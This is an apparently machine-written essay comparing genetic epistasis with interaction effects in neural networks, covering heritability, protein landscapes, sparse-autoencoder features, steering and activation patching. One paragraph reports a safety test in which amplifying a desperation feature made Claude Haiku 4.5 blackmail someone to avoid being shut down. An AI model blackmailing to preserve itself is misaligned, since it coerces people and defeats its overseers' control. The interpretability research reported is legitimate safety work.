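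*An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability* (Hemani, Knott and Haley, 2013) argues that most of the genetic variance that survives selection is non-additive, so the additive variance geneticists estimate is probably an artefact of this non-additive variance. It adds that a study can easily miss interactions if it measures markers near the causal variants instead of the variants themselves. If each marker captures 80% of the variation at its locus, the markers keep 80% of the additive variance but only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the variance from pairwise interactions.

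### Yeast crosses, where the frequencies are known

Breeding a population in which every variant is equally common can avoid the frequency problem. In *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues (2015) crossed a laboratory strain of yeast with one from a vineyard, so each variant occurs in about half of the offspring. They measured 20 growth traits in 4,390 offspring. Additive effects accounted for a median of 43% of the variance and pairwise interactions for 9%. The largest effect of a single locus explained 26% of the variance in a trait, and the largest interaction explained 3.3%. They had favoured traits that seemed likely to involve interactions, so 9% may be somewhat high.

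Most of the interacting loci also had detectable effects individually. Bloom and colleagues scanned all pairs of loci and found 205 interactions, and at least one locus had such an effect in all but 16 of them.

One still cannot tell from these figures how many genes interact. At p = 0.5, a pair of genes that affects a trait only through the product x₁x₂ contributes one-third of its variance as interaction. Bloom and colleagues attributed about 17.5% of the combined additive and pairwise-interaction variance to interaction. A trait would show the same split if slightly more than half of that variance came from x₁x₂ pairs and the rest from purely additive loci. Bloom and colleagues also note that a small interaction share does not imply that interactions are absent or unimportant.

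Results differ in other yeast populations. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* describes a cross among more than two parents, in which all genetic effects together explained at least 95% of the variance in each of ten traits. Additive effects alone explained between 38% and 76%, leaving a much larger gap between the two. Some of this gap may not be epistasis, since Bloom and colleagues warn that such comparisons can pick up other persistent differences between strains.

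Real traits can also require more than two variants. Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, traced an unusual shape of yeast colony to five loci that produce it collectively. At each locus, they found a gene whose deletion made the shape disappear. For a trait that needs k independent variants, the additive share is

kpᵏ⁻¹(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)

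A five-way interaction (k = 5) can look mostly additive if the variants are common enough. Its additive share is 16% at p = 0.5 and 80% at p = 0.9.

### Phantom heritability

Interactions can also inflate heritability estimates from relatives and so create a gap that no new variant would fill. Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012), in *The mystery of missing heritability*, call this gap phantom heritability and express it as a share of the apparent heritability:

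phantom share = 1 − (true h²) / (apparent h²)

Zuk and colleagues use a simple model to show how much interactions can inflate estimates of heritability. Many biological processes run only as fast as their scarcest input, as when a cell builds a molecular complex from several proteins in fixed proportions. In their limiting pathway model, a trait equals the lowest of k inputs, and each input is itself additive. With k = 4 and particular values for heritability and shared environment, identical twins have a correlation of 0.624 and fraternal twins 0.354. The usual formula doubles the difference and gives a heritability of 0.54, but the additive effects of all the variants account for only 0.254. A perfect GWAS would therefore seem to explain only 47% of the heritability, even though it had found every variant.

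The 71 loci then known for Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, explained 21.5% of its heritability when genetic effects were assumed to add up, but would explain 57.5% if the disease depended on three limiting inputs.

Interactions between variants are much harder to detect than the variants themselves. Zuk and colleagues consider two fairly common variants in different pathways, each of which raises the risk of a disease 1.3-fold. They calculate that, for an even chance of detection, a study needs about 4,900 people to find the variants and about 450,000 to find their interaction. Researchers with 100,000 participants could therefore find every locus, detect no epistasis, and wrongly conclude that the trait was additive.

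Zuk and colleagues did not claim that missing heritability was mostly phantom, and they expected many more variants to be found. They recommended comparing people who are barely related, since such people rarely share whole combinations of variants. Wainschtein and colleagues later did roughly this for height, and their estimate from sequenced genomes recovered most of the heritability that twin studies suggest, which leaves little room for phantom heritability. Stringer, Derks and colleagues (2013) examined the model itself in *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis*. The Infinitesimal's *Beneath the surface of the sum*, an essay on when genetic interactions matter, concludes from their simulations that a large phantom share is generally compatible with realistic twin correlations only if shared environment also has a large effect. The model is a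 good demonstration that interactions can go undetected, but it is weaker as an account of any particular trait.

### Prediction and intervention

The Infinitesimal also reports simulations of traits in which variants act only in pairs. When the variants spanned the full range of frequencies, additive effects captured more than 80% of the genetic variance. When all the variants had frequencies below 20%, additive effects captured less than half.

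The simulation also changed people's genes to lower a trait such as cholesterol, neutralising in each person the variant with the largest trait-raising effect in the population. The trait usually fell where additive effects had captured most of the variance, but it often rose where they had not, because a variant that raises cholesterol on average can lower it in someone with an unusual combination of variants. An additive model can therefore guide intervention fairly well in some populations, even when the mechanism is entirely interactive.

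Human data have not settled how much epistasis there is in Fisher's sense. *The Infinitesimal* cites a search for interactions among about 1,000 height variants in some 3.6 million people, which found none. But *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* reports signs of interaction in all 25 traits examined in the UK Biobank and in 23 of 25 in a Japanese database. Both results could be right, because the second method looks for the combined signal of many interactions and does not have to identify any single pair. Such signals call for caution, though. *The Infinitesimal* notes that one set of reported interactions affecting gene activity came largely from poorly tagged causal variants and inflated test statistics, and that the journal eventually retracted the paper.

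The essay also describes a study of women with damaging variants in *BRCA1* or *BRCA2*, genes that help repair DNA. A score built from common variants predicted breast cancer about equally well in carriers and non-carriers. Each standard deviation of the score multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.44 in carriers and 1.57 in non-carriers, a difference well within chance. The Infinitesimal calls the relationship remarkably additive, but it is additive on the log-odds scale and would not be on another scale.

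### The same inputs on three scales

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 always adds the same amount to the log-odds, but it raises a 10% risk to 14% and a 50% risk to 60%. A geneticist who measures effects in percentage points will therefore find an interaction that is absent in log-odds.

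In this example, a system's log-odds of giving the right answer start at −4, and each of two inputs adds 2. The loss in the last row is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, the standard score for training language models.

| Scale | Neither input | One input | Both inputs | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
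| Loss | 4.018 | 2.127 | 0.693 | +0.46 |

The system does the same thing in all three rows, but the apparent interaction between the inputs changes with the scale. In log-odds, the inputs are independent. In probability, they seem to reinforce each other, since each alone adds about 0.10 and together they add 0.48. In loss, they seem partly redundant, since each alone lowers the loss by 1.89 and together they lower it by 3.33, less than the sum of 3.78.

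The interaction in probability also depends on the starting log-odds. If the same inputs act on log-odds of −2, the interaction is zero, and if they act on log-odds of 0, it is −0.28. A researcher who scored this system in probabilities would find synergy on hard questions and redundancy on easy ones.

Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps outcomes in the same order. This happens when an input raises the outcome in one context but lowers it or has no effect in another. For example, if a trait is y = x₁x₂, the first variant raises y only when the second is present. Such interactions are better evidence about the mechanism than ones that a logarithm would remove.

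Even this test can fail if the measurement has a floor. Suppose two mutations each add 2 to a quantity that starts at 0, and an instrument registers nothing below 3. It will read zero for either mutation alone and a positive value for both together, which looks like a pure interaction even though the underlying effects are additive.

### Global epistasis in proteins

Proteins are useful for studying floors and curves because researchers can make nearly every combination of a small set of mutations and measure each one. A mutation may shift the energy that holds a protein in its folded shape, and such shifts may simply add. But the fraction of molecules folded at any moment depends on that energy through an S-shaped curve, like the one that converts log-odds into probabilities. A mutation that barely changes this fraction in a very stable protein can therefore greatly reduce it in one that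 is close to unfolding. Global (or nonspecific) epistasis is the part of the interaction that comes from such a shared curve, while specific epistasis comes from particular amino acids affecting one another.

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalysed 20 datasets covering antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and others. The datasets varied between 3 and 16 positions in a protein and had up to 160,000 possible combinations. The model first adds up the effects of a variant's amino acids, and of any groups of them, into a score s. It then predicts the measurement from the curve

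y = L + (U − L) / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where L and U are the lower and upper limits of what can be measured. Park and colleagues fitted the model to some of the variants and tested it on the rest. The table gives the median share of variance it explained.

| Effects in the model | Without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Single amino acids | 59% | 92% |
| Singles and pairs | 87% | 96% |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 95% | 98% |

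A curve with only two adjustable numbers removed most of the apparent interaction. The effect was largest in an antibody dataset where 99.9% of the variants sat at the lower limit of the measurable range. There, single effects explained 1% of the variance without the curve and 97% with it. The curve made little difference in a dataset where almost every variant was inside the measurable range. These results don't rule out strong higher-order interactions for particular variants, but in every dataset no more than 2% of variants fell far from the prediction of the model with single and pairwise effects.

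Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, responded to an earlier version of Park and colleagues' paper, which used some of their datasets. They object first to the claim that the new method is more accurate than the original analyses. Park and colleagues define each effect relative to the average of all sequences, whereas the older approach uses one starting sequence as the reference. Dupic and colleagues illustrate the difference with two loci and outcomes of 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the x₁x₂ case again. Relative to a starting sequence, there are no single effects and the interaction is 1. Relative to the average, the two single effects and the interaction all have coefficients of ¼. Both sets of numbers describe the same four outcomes. Dupic and colleagues show that, for sites with two possible states, fitting either version by least squares gives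 identical predictions.

Their other main objection is to the curve. Many of the 20 datasets already report a free energy, the quantity on which effects are supposed to add, so Dupic and colleagues see no biochemical reason to transform it further with a curve. They argue that doing so can distort the biology.

In *Response to "Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple"*, Park and colleagues agree that the two versions give the same predictions and divide the variance in the same way when fitted by regression, but maintain that the fitted numbers then misrepresent the effects the older approach defines. They reply to the point about the curve that every instrument has a limited range, including those that measure free energy.

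The first disagreement is largely about which coefficients should be called "interactions", and no experiment will settle it. The second is empirical, and the evidence favours Park and colleagues for most of these datasets. The curve improved the fit more when more variants sat at the limits, as a limited range would produce. But a biologist who wants the mechanism needs to know whether a limit comes from the protein or the instrument, and cannot tell this from a good fit.

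Experiments on the stability of SH3 domains, a common protein building block, also support a fairly simple picture. In *One billion year old rules of protein stability revealed* (2025), Albert Escobedo compares proteins to Lego rather than Jenga, because a single change rarely destabilizes the whole structure. These results concern amino acids within one protein, which may interact quite differently from genes across a genome.

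### Choosing prompts and scores for a network

For a neural network, the counterpart of a population is the set of inputs researchers test it on. Suppose a behaviour requires two features, each active on 1% of ordinary text and independent of the other. The additive share of the behaviour's variance is then about 2%. If researchers build a test set in which each feature is active half the time, the additive share rises to 67%. If they keep only prompts that produce the behaviour, both features are always active, so the behaviour doesn't vary and the additive share is undefined.

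The reassuring result from genetics may therefore not carry over. Hill and colleagues found mostly additive variance partly because populations contain many common variants, which contribute most of the variance. An SAE's features are sparse by design, so a pair of them would sit near the top of the first table. Features that tend to be active together would look more additive, and if they were always active together, either one would predict the behaviour perfectly.

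Working with one input at a time does not avoid the problem, because an explanation can be exactly additive on one prompt without showing whether the parts interact. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) describes a class of networks whose output on any single input equals an exact weighted sum of the input's parts. The interactions are in how the weights change from one input to the next. The team recovered interactions between pairs of simulated genes from such a network only by averaging the weights over all combinations of the two genes.

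The choice of scale matters just as much. A language model produces a number called a logit for each possible next word, and the log-odds between two words equal the difference between their logits. The last step from the model's running total to its logits is linear apart from a normalisation, so direct contributions to a logit difference roughly add. The same contributions will show interactions if the researcher measures probabilities or loss, as in the table of three scales. Measuring accuracy distorts them even more. If two components each add 2 to a log-odds of −3, the model's preferred answer is right only when both are present, so accuracy follows the x₁x₂ pattern even though the contributions to the log-odds are perfectly additive.

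Logit differences are therefore suited to questions about mechanism and probabilities to questions about how often a model will do something. Researchers who measure how close the effects of SAE features are to additive need to say which scale they used, because the result could differ between the two even for the same features and prompts.

Some interactions in a network are not artefacts of the score. Tzanakakis and colleagues measured interactions in loss, and their DNABERT-2 result is too large for that choice to explain. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, removing one row of weights cut the typical probability of the right answer by 2.2%, removing the other cut it by 0.6%, and removing both cut it by 87%. Their SmolLM2 result is firmer still, because removing the first row of weights nearly quadrupled the loss in the intact model but very slightly lowered it once the second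 row was gone. These effects go in opposite directions, so no change of scale that preserves the order of outcomes can make them equal.

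## Whether labelled features predict what happens when they are changed

To measure an interaction between features, researchers must first know what changing each feature does. They usually start with weaker evidence, which is the kind of text on which the feature is active. A feature found this way resembles a hit from a genome-wide association study (GWAS), and geneticists often had to change genes in the laboratory before they could use a hit to explain a trait.

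### How features get their labels

In *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from the AI company Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) say the standard way to label a feature is to read the passages that activate it most strongly. They also check which output words the feature directly makes more likely. Because there are so many features, researchers often have a language model write the labels, then score how well each label predicts the feature's activity in other passages.

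A label can score well even if the network has learned nothing. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a version of the small language model GPT-2 with random weights in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Automatic labels for the features could still get high scores, presumably because even a random network responds differently to different words.

A feature's label is also not enough to predict how a model's behaviour will change when someone steers it by adding or suppressing that feature. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that a label may describe when a feature is active rather than what changing it does. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

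### Correlations with the right answer

Researchers who want to change a behaviour can look for features whose activity correlates with the output, much as geneticists use a GWAS to find variants that correlate with a trait. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests how well such correlations predict the effect of changing a feature.

They tested four language models, each with a published SAE at one layer, on eleven tasks such as naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word and adding two numbers. The outcome was the log-probability of the right answer. They selected features on 7,063 prompts with a statistical method for finding important variables, then ablated those features one at a time on other prompts.

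To turn a correlation into a prediction, Guo and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the outcome to the feature's strength, and read off what removing the feature should do. They compared this with a prediction from the model's gradient, which gives the rate at which the outcome changes as each activation changes. If F is the outcome, h the activations and Δ the edit, the gradient predicts a change of

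Δ · ∇F(h)

The table gives the share of ablations for which each method predicted the direction of the effect.

| Model | Gradient | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The correlations look worse than chance because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. Their line used only the feature's strength at the last position in the prompt, and many features that mattered were never active there, so it predicted no change for them. When they averaged over the whole prompt, this problem almost disappeared, but the correlation and the gradient still disagreed about the direction in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of average. Some of that disagreement is noise. In a separate analysis of steering, the correlation and the gradient both clearly differed from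 zero in 141 cases, and they had opposite signs in 27 of those (19%). This is a better estimate of how often a clearly nonzero correlation predicts the wrong direction.

The correlations also exaggerated the effects of steering. In the median case, the effect estimated from the gradient was 3% to 5% of the effect implied by the correlation, and the gradient estimate was almost exactly right for small steering steps.

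Guo and colleagues then asked which of the selected features would steer the model most strongly. The feature with the top discovery score was the strongest in 4 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with an average of 3.3 for random choice. The gradient correctly predicted the strongest feature in all 28 when the change to the feature was small, in 16 when the change was as large as the feature's highest natural activation, and in 5 when it was five times that. A gradient describes the model's response near its current state, so it becomes less reliable as the change grows.

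One illustrative example, chosen afterwards, is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the top-ranked of 39 selected features barely changed this probability, but removing the 23rd-ranked feature, a much smaller edit, raised it to 0.403.

The discovery scores were of some use. When Guo and colleagues ablated up to ten of the highest-scoring features together, the outcome moved by an average of 0.10 to 0.79 standard deviations, depending on the model. On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was larger than when they chose features by gradient. Features chosen for the steepness of the fitted line had almost no effect, at less than 0.03. A good association method can therefore produce a useful shortlist of features, as a GWAS can for genetic variants, even though it gives little information about what each one does.

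### Linkage inside a network

Guo and colleagues give a simple example of perfect correlation without causation. Suppose two numbers in a model's activations are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first correlates perfectly with the output, but changing it alone does not affect the output. A geneticist would recognise this as linkage. More prompts of the same kind would not show which number matters, because the two would be equal in all of them. But an interpretability researcher can find out by changing only the first number and checking whether the output changes.

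The output in this example is additive, so a gap between correlation and intervention does not imply any epistasis. Guo and colleagues show that the gap is an exact sum of three terms:

- The omitted-variable term covers cases like the two equal numbers, where the correlation picks up activations that the edit leaves alone. It was the largest term when they set features to zero.
- The curvature term would vanish if the output were a linear function of the activations. It was the largest when they set features to their average value instead.
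- The covariance term appears when the model is more (or less) sensitive to a feature on the prompts where the feature is stronger. It made up 2% to 11% of the total size of the terms.

Interactions between features and a curved response to a single feature could both contribute to the curvature term, and the calculation does not distinguish between them. Correlated activations are therefore an ordinary explanation for much of the gap.

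Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap for truthfulness. They started with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to track whether a statement is true. They then instructed Gemma-2-9B to give false answers about factual statements, and ranked its SAE features once by alignment with the probe and once by the gradient of the model's answer. The top 200 features in each ranking had 22 in common, compared with about 2 expected by chance.

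When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked highly on both lists, the model's answer changed for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The difference between the first two groups was smaller, at 12% against 9%, when the features were ranked on one half of the statements and tested on the other. Alignment with the probe therefore helped predict whether removing features would change answers, since even the probe-only features had far more effect than random ones. It was less useful for predicting how the answers would change. Of 90 answers that flipped in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", so removing truth-related features biased the model towards "False" without making it more honest.

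### Downstream connections

Goel and colleagues asked a model the colour of grass and examined two features that were active on the word "green". The features activated on similar passages and promoted green-related words. Suppressing feature A left the answer as "Green", but suppressing feature B changed it to "Red".

Goel and colleagues traced the difference to the later features that each one influences, which they ranked by connection strength, weighted by how the features are active together on real text. Feature A mostly influences features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, whereas feature B influences features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". When they asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing feature A changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. Feature A had seemed to have no effect because they had tested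 it on the wrong question, much as a laboratory that studied the wrong cells would have missed the effect of the *FTO* variants.

To see if this generalises, they collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to steer. The score is 0 if the feature that steered the model comes first and 1 if it comes last, so guessing averages 0.5.

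| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Activating passages | 0.457 |
| Activating passages and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating passages alone, Opus did little better than chance. That result makes labels look weaker than they generally are, because Goel and colleagues chose groups whose members looked alike. They also tested only ten groups, and they call the improvement modest. Still, the idea is sensible, and it resembles how Ota and colleagues followed each gene's influence through the cell to haemoglobin. Extending it to all the features active on one prompt leads to an attribution graph, a map of how features influenced one another and the output.

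The same problem comes up in safety work. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a scenario where an AI system could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses. Amplifying one of the features made it blackmail, but amplifying the others, which had similar labels, did not. The feature that caused blackmail was connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. An auditor who relied on the labels could easily have monitored the wrong feature.

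### A dictionary checked against real genes

Nobody has an independent list of the concepts a language model should contain, but biologists have lists of which genes work together. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, each trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Geneformer receives a cell as a list of genes ranked by activity, roughly as a language model receives a sentence.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of both models, which gave 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and checked whether they appeared together in databases of pathways and protein interactions more often than by chance. About 52% of the Geneformer features and 31% of the scGPT features received at least one label.

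In Geneformer, the labels partly predicted what happened when features were changed. Kendiukhov set 50 well-labelled features to zero, one at a time, and compared how much the model's output changed for genes that matched the label and for all other genes. The median ratio of the first change to the second was 2.36, and for six features it was above 10. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, so the labels did not predict the effect, but that test was flawed because Kendiukhov had not saved the cells' real activity values and gave every gene the same value instead.

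A harder test used CRISPR interference, a technique that turns down a chosen gene in a living cell. Kendiukhov ran data from K562 cells, the leukaemia line Ota and colleagues used, through Geneformer. Each cell had one of 100 genes turned down. Of these genes, 48 encode transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes, and a database lists many of their targets. If Geneformer had learned which genes each transcription factor controls, turning down a transcription factor should change the features associated with its targets.

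At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes, but the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. Geneformer's features responded to the change in the cell but usually did not represent which genes the missing factor controls.

The fault could lie in the SAEs, which Kendiukhov had trained only on K562 cells, or in Geneformer itself. Kendiukhov therefore trained new SAEs on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. The count rose to 5 of 48, but the five included none of the original three, which suggests that the matches were largely luck. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer is the limiting factor, because it has learned which genes tend to be active together but little about which gene controls which.

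That diagnosis is plausible, since a model trained to predict gene activity can do well from correlations alone. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov also reports that, in a gene-level check against CRISPR data, the predicted direction of effects was right only 56.4% of the time. The graph that Ota and colleagues built from experiments on genes did better, though on a different task.

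But the retraining rules out only one fault in the dictionary. The new SAEs had the same size and sparsity as the old ones, so a different kind of dictionary might still do better. The list of known targets is also incomplete, and the average gene changed only 2.5 features, which left few chances for a match.

More importantly, nobody changed a feature in the CRISPR test. It measured how well Geneformer models a cell, so even a perfect feature dictionary would fail if the model were poor. To explain a network's behaviour, researchers need to know what changing a feature does inside the network. The Geneformer labels predicted this moderately well.

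Labels did not indicate which features affected the most later features. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), Kendiukhov ablated all 4,065 sufficiently active features at one layer of Geneformer and counted how many later features each one affected. Of the 20 with the most connections, 12 (60%) had labels, close to the 54% among all the features. A researcher who studied only labelled features would have missed the other eight.

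### Another seed, another dictionary

The experiments so far treated each dictionary as fixed, but its features, unlike loci, can change when researchers retrain it. An SAE starts training from random values set by a number called a seed, and a different seed can produce a different dictionary for the same network.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

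This is better than the figure from Barez and colleagues, who report fewer than half, but stability varies with the model, the layer and the type of SAE. One older type had almost no unstable features, but its reconstructions were less accurate. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at around 8%.

The unstable features affect the model's predictions less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features from GPT-2 for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often, and removing the stable ones still changed its predictions much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

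Although the individual directions of even these features differ between dictionaries, together they span much the same region of activation space in each one, so they are not just noise. Similarly, two surveyors could describe the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other using north-east and north-west.

Some methods can find or produce more stable features. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, predict stability from a single training run and find that features with many close neighbours are more likely to recur. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change to the training method makes dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B more similar across seeds.

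However, two features can point in nearly the same direction and still do different things, because they may be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that process images. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its closest match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output, δ and δ′. The pair passed if

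‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

A match only just passes if its effect has the right direction but half the right size. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings, and the pass rates were 12%, 41% and 70%. When Li shuffled the matches at random, none passed. In the setting with the 12% pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching directions failed.

The low figure may partly reflect an SAE that was hardly sparse, with 552 features active on each image patch, compared with 76 in the best setting, and the same percentages may not hold for language models. But Li also tried to reproduce each ablation with a weighted combination of features from the second dictionary, and in the worst setting this raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345. So researchers cannot always translate a result from one dictionary into another, even by combining many features.

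This makes the catalogue of features harder to build on than the catalogue of genetic loci. Every laboratory could study the same stretch of DNA throughout the search for the mechanism at *FTO*, whereas a finding about a feature is known to hold in only one dictionary until someone checks it in another.

The choice of dictionary can even determine whether an interaction exists. Suppose a behaviour equals the product of two features' strengths, y = uv, which is a pure interaction. A second dictionary could describe the same plane with the features s = u + v and t = u − v. Then

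y = (s² − t²) / 4

and the effects of s and t add exactly. The network has not changed, but the interaction has gone. Researchers who find an interaction between two features should therefore check that both features are stable before they treat it as a fact about the network.

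## What tests of one component at a time leave out

Guo, Li and Chen ablated SAE features one at a time, so they measured what each feature contributed while the rest of the model was still working. That contribution can change when another part is removed. The best-documented case is a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small. Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier words in a text to the current position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from zero, so L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9.

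### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small gets this right. The model finds the name that occurs twice, rules it out and outputs the other one. In their account, 26 of the 144 heads take part:

- Three duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Four induction heads, with input from two previous token heads, detect the same thing by another route.
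- Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this signal to steer later heads away from "John".
- Three name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads push against "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues speculate that they let the model hedge, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.
- Eight backup name mover heads normally contribute little, but take over if someone removes the name movers.

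The usual score, called the margin here, is the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". Direct contributions to the margin roughly add, so the choice of scale is unlikely to explain a large interaction in it.

### Two ways to patch a head

Activation patching needs two inputs. The clean input, a, is the sentence about Mary and John. The corrupted input, a′, is the same sentence with three new names, so that no name repeats. If M is the component under test and Y is the margin, there are four possible runs:

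| Run | Input to the model | Activation of M |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | Clean | Clean |
| Y(a′) | Corrupted | Corrupted |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | Corrupted | Clean |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | Clean | Corrupted |

Researchers can start from the corrupted run and restore M, which they call denoising, or start from the clean run and corrupt M, which they call noising. Both seem to measure how much M matters. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Sankaran Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that they measure different quantities:

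PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE is the pure indirect effect, which denoising measures. NIE is the natural indirect effect, which noising measures, and noising is the default method in the field. Subtracting PIE from NIE gives the interaction term:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

INT is the same pairwise interaction as E_AB. Let change A switch M from its corrupted activation to its clean one, and let change B do the same for everything that reaches the output without going through M. Starting from the corrupted run, d_A is PIE, d_B is Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), and d_AB is Y(a) − Y(a′). Then d_AB − d_A − d_B equals INT. So noising gives only the sum of M's pure effect and its interaction with the rest of the model. Geneticists have the same problem when disabling a gene has different effects in different strains of mice.

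Suppose component M and the rest of a network each contribute 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The output could be 1 when either contributes 1, or only when both do.

| The output needs | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either contribution | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both contributions | 0 | +1 | 1 |

Noising misses a component that has a substitute, and denoising misses one that needs a partner.

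### Why the interaction is hard to avoid

A transformer's components add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. The later layers receive M's output along with everything that was already in the stream and the outputs of the other heads in M's layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the route around M the bypass. Patching M does not change the bypass, so the later layers apply nonlinear functions to a mixture of M's output from one input and everything else from the other. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, so patching a different component does not avoid this mixing.

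The interaction can still be zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the difference between M's clean and corrupted outputs, δ_B is the same difference for the bypass, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the margin with respect to the residual stream. INT is zero if M's output or the bypass is the same for both inputs, or if the later layers respond linearly. More generally, INT is zero whenever the effects of the two changes add.

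The tool Tracr compiles hand-written programs into transformer weights, and researchers use its output to check whether their methods recover a known circuit. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the variables rarely affect one another by accident. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component or input. A method can therefore do well on these tests even if it can't handle interactions.

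In trained models, the size of the interaction depends heavily on how different the two inputs are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Corrupted input | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
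| Indirect object | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Choosing a later year | The starting year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | New names, with none repeated | 0.509 |

For the last two tasks, the correlation was even lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. In these models, which heads look important depends mostly on which of two standard experiments the researcher runs.

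Using nearly identical inputs would remove the interaction and bring the rankings closer together, but it would also remove most of the evidence that the four induction heads do anything. When the two names are swapped, both inputs still contain a repeated name, and all four heads rank outside the top 26 under noising. When new names are used instead, one of the heads, L5H5, ranks second.

### What noising does to individual heads

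These are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts with new names:

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | +0.197 | +0.794 | +0.991 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

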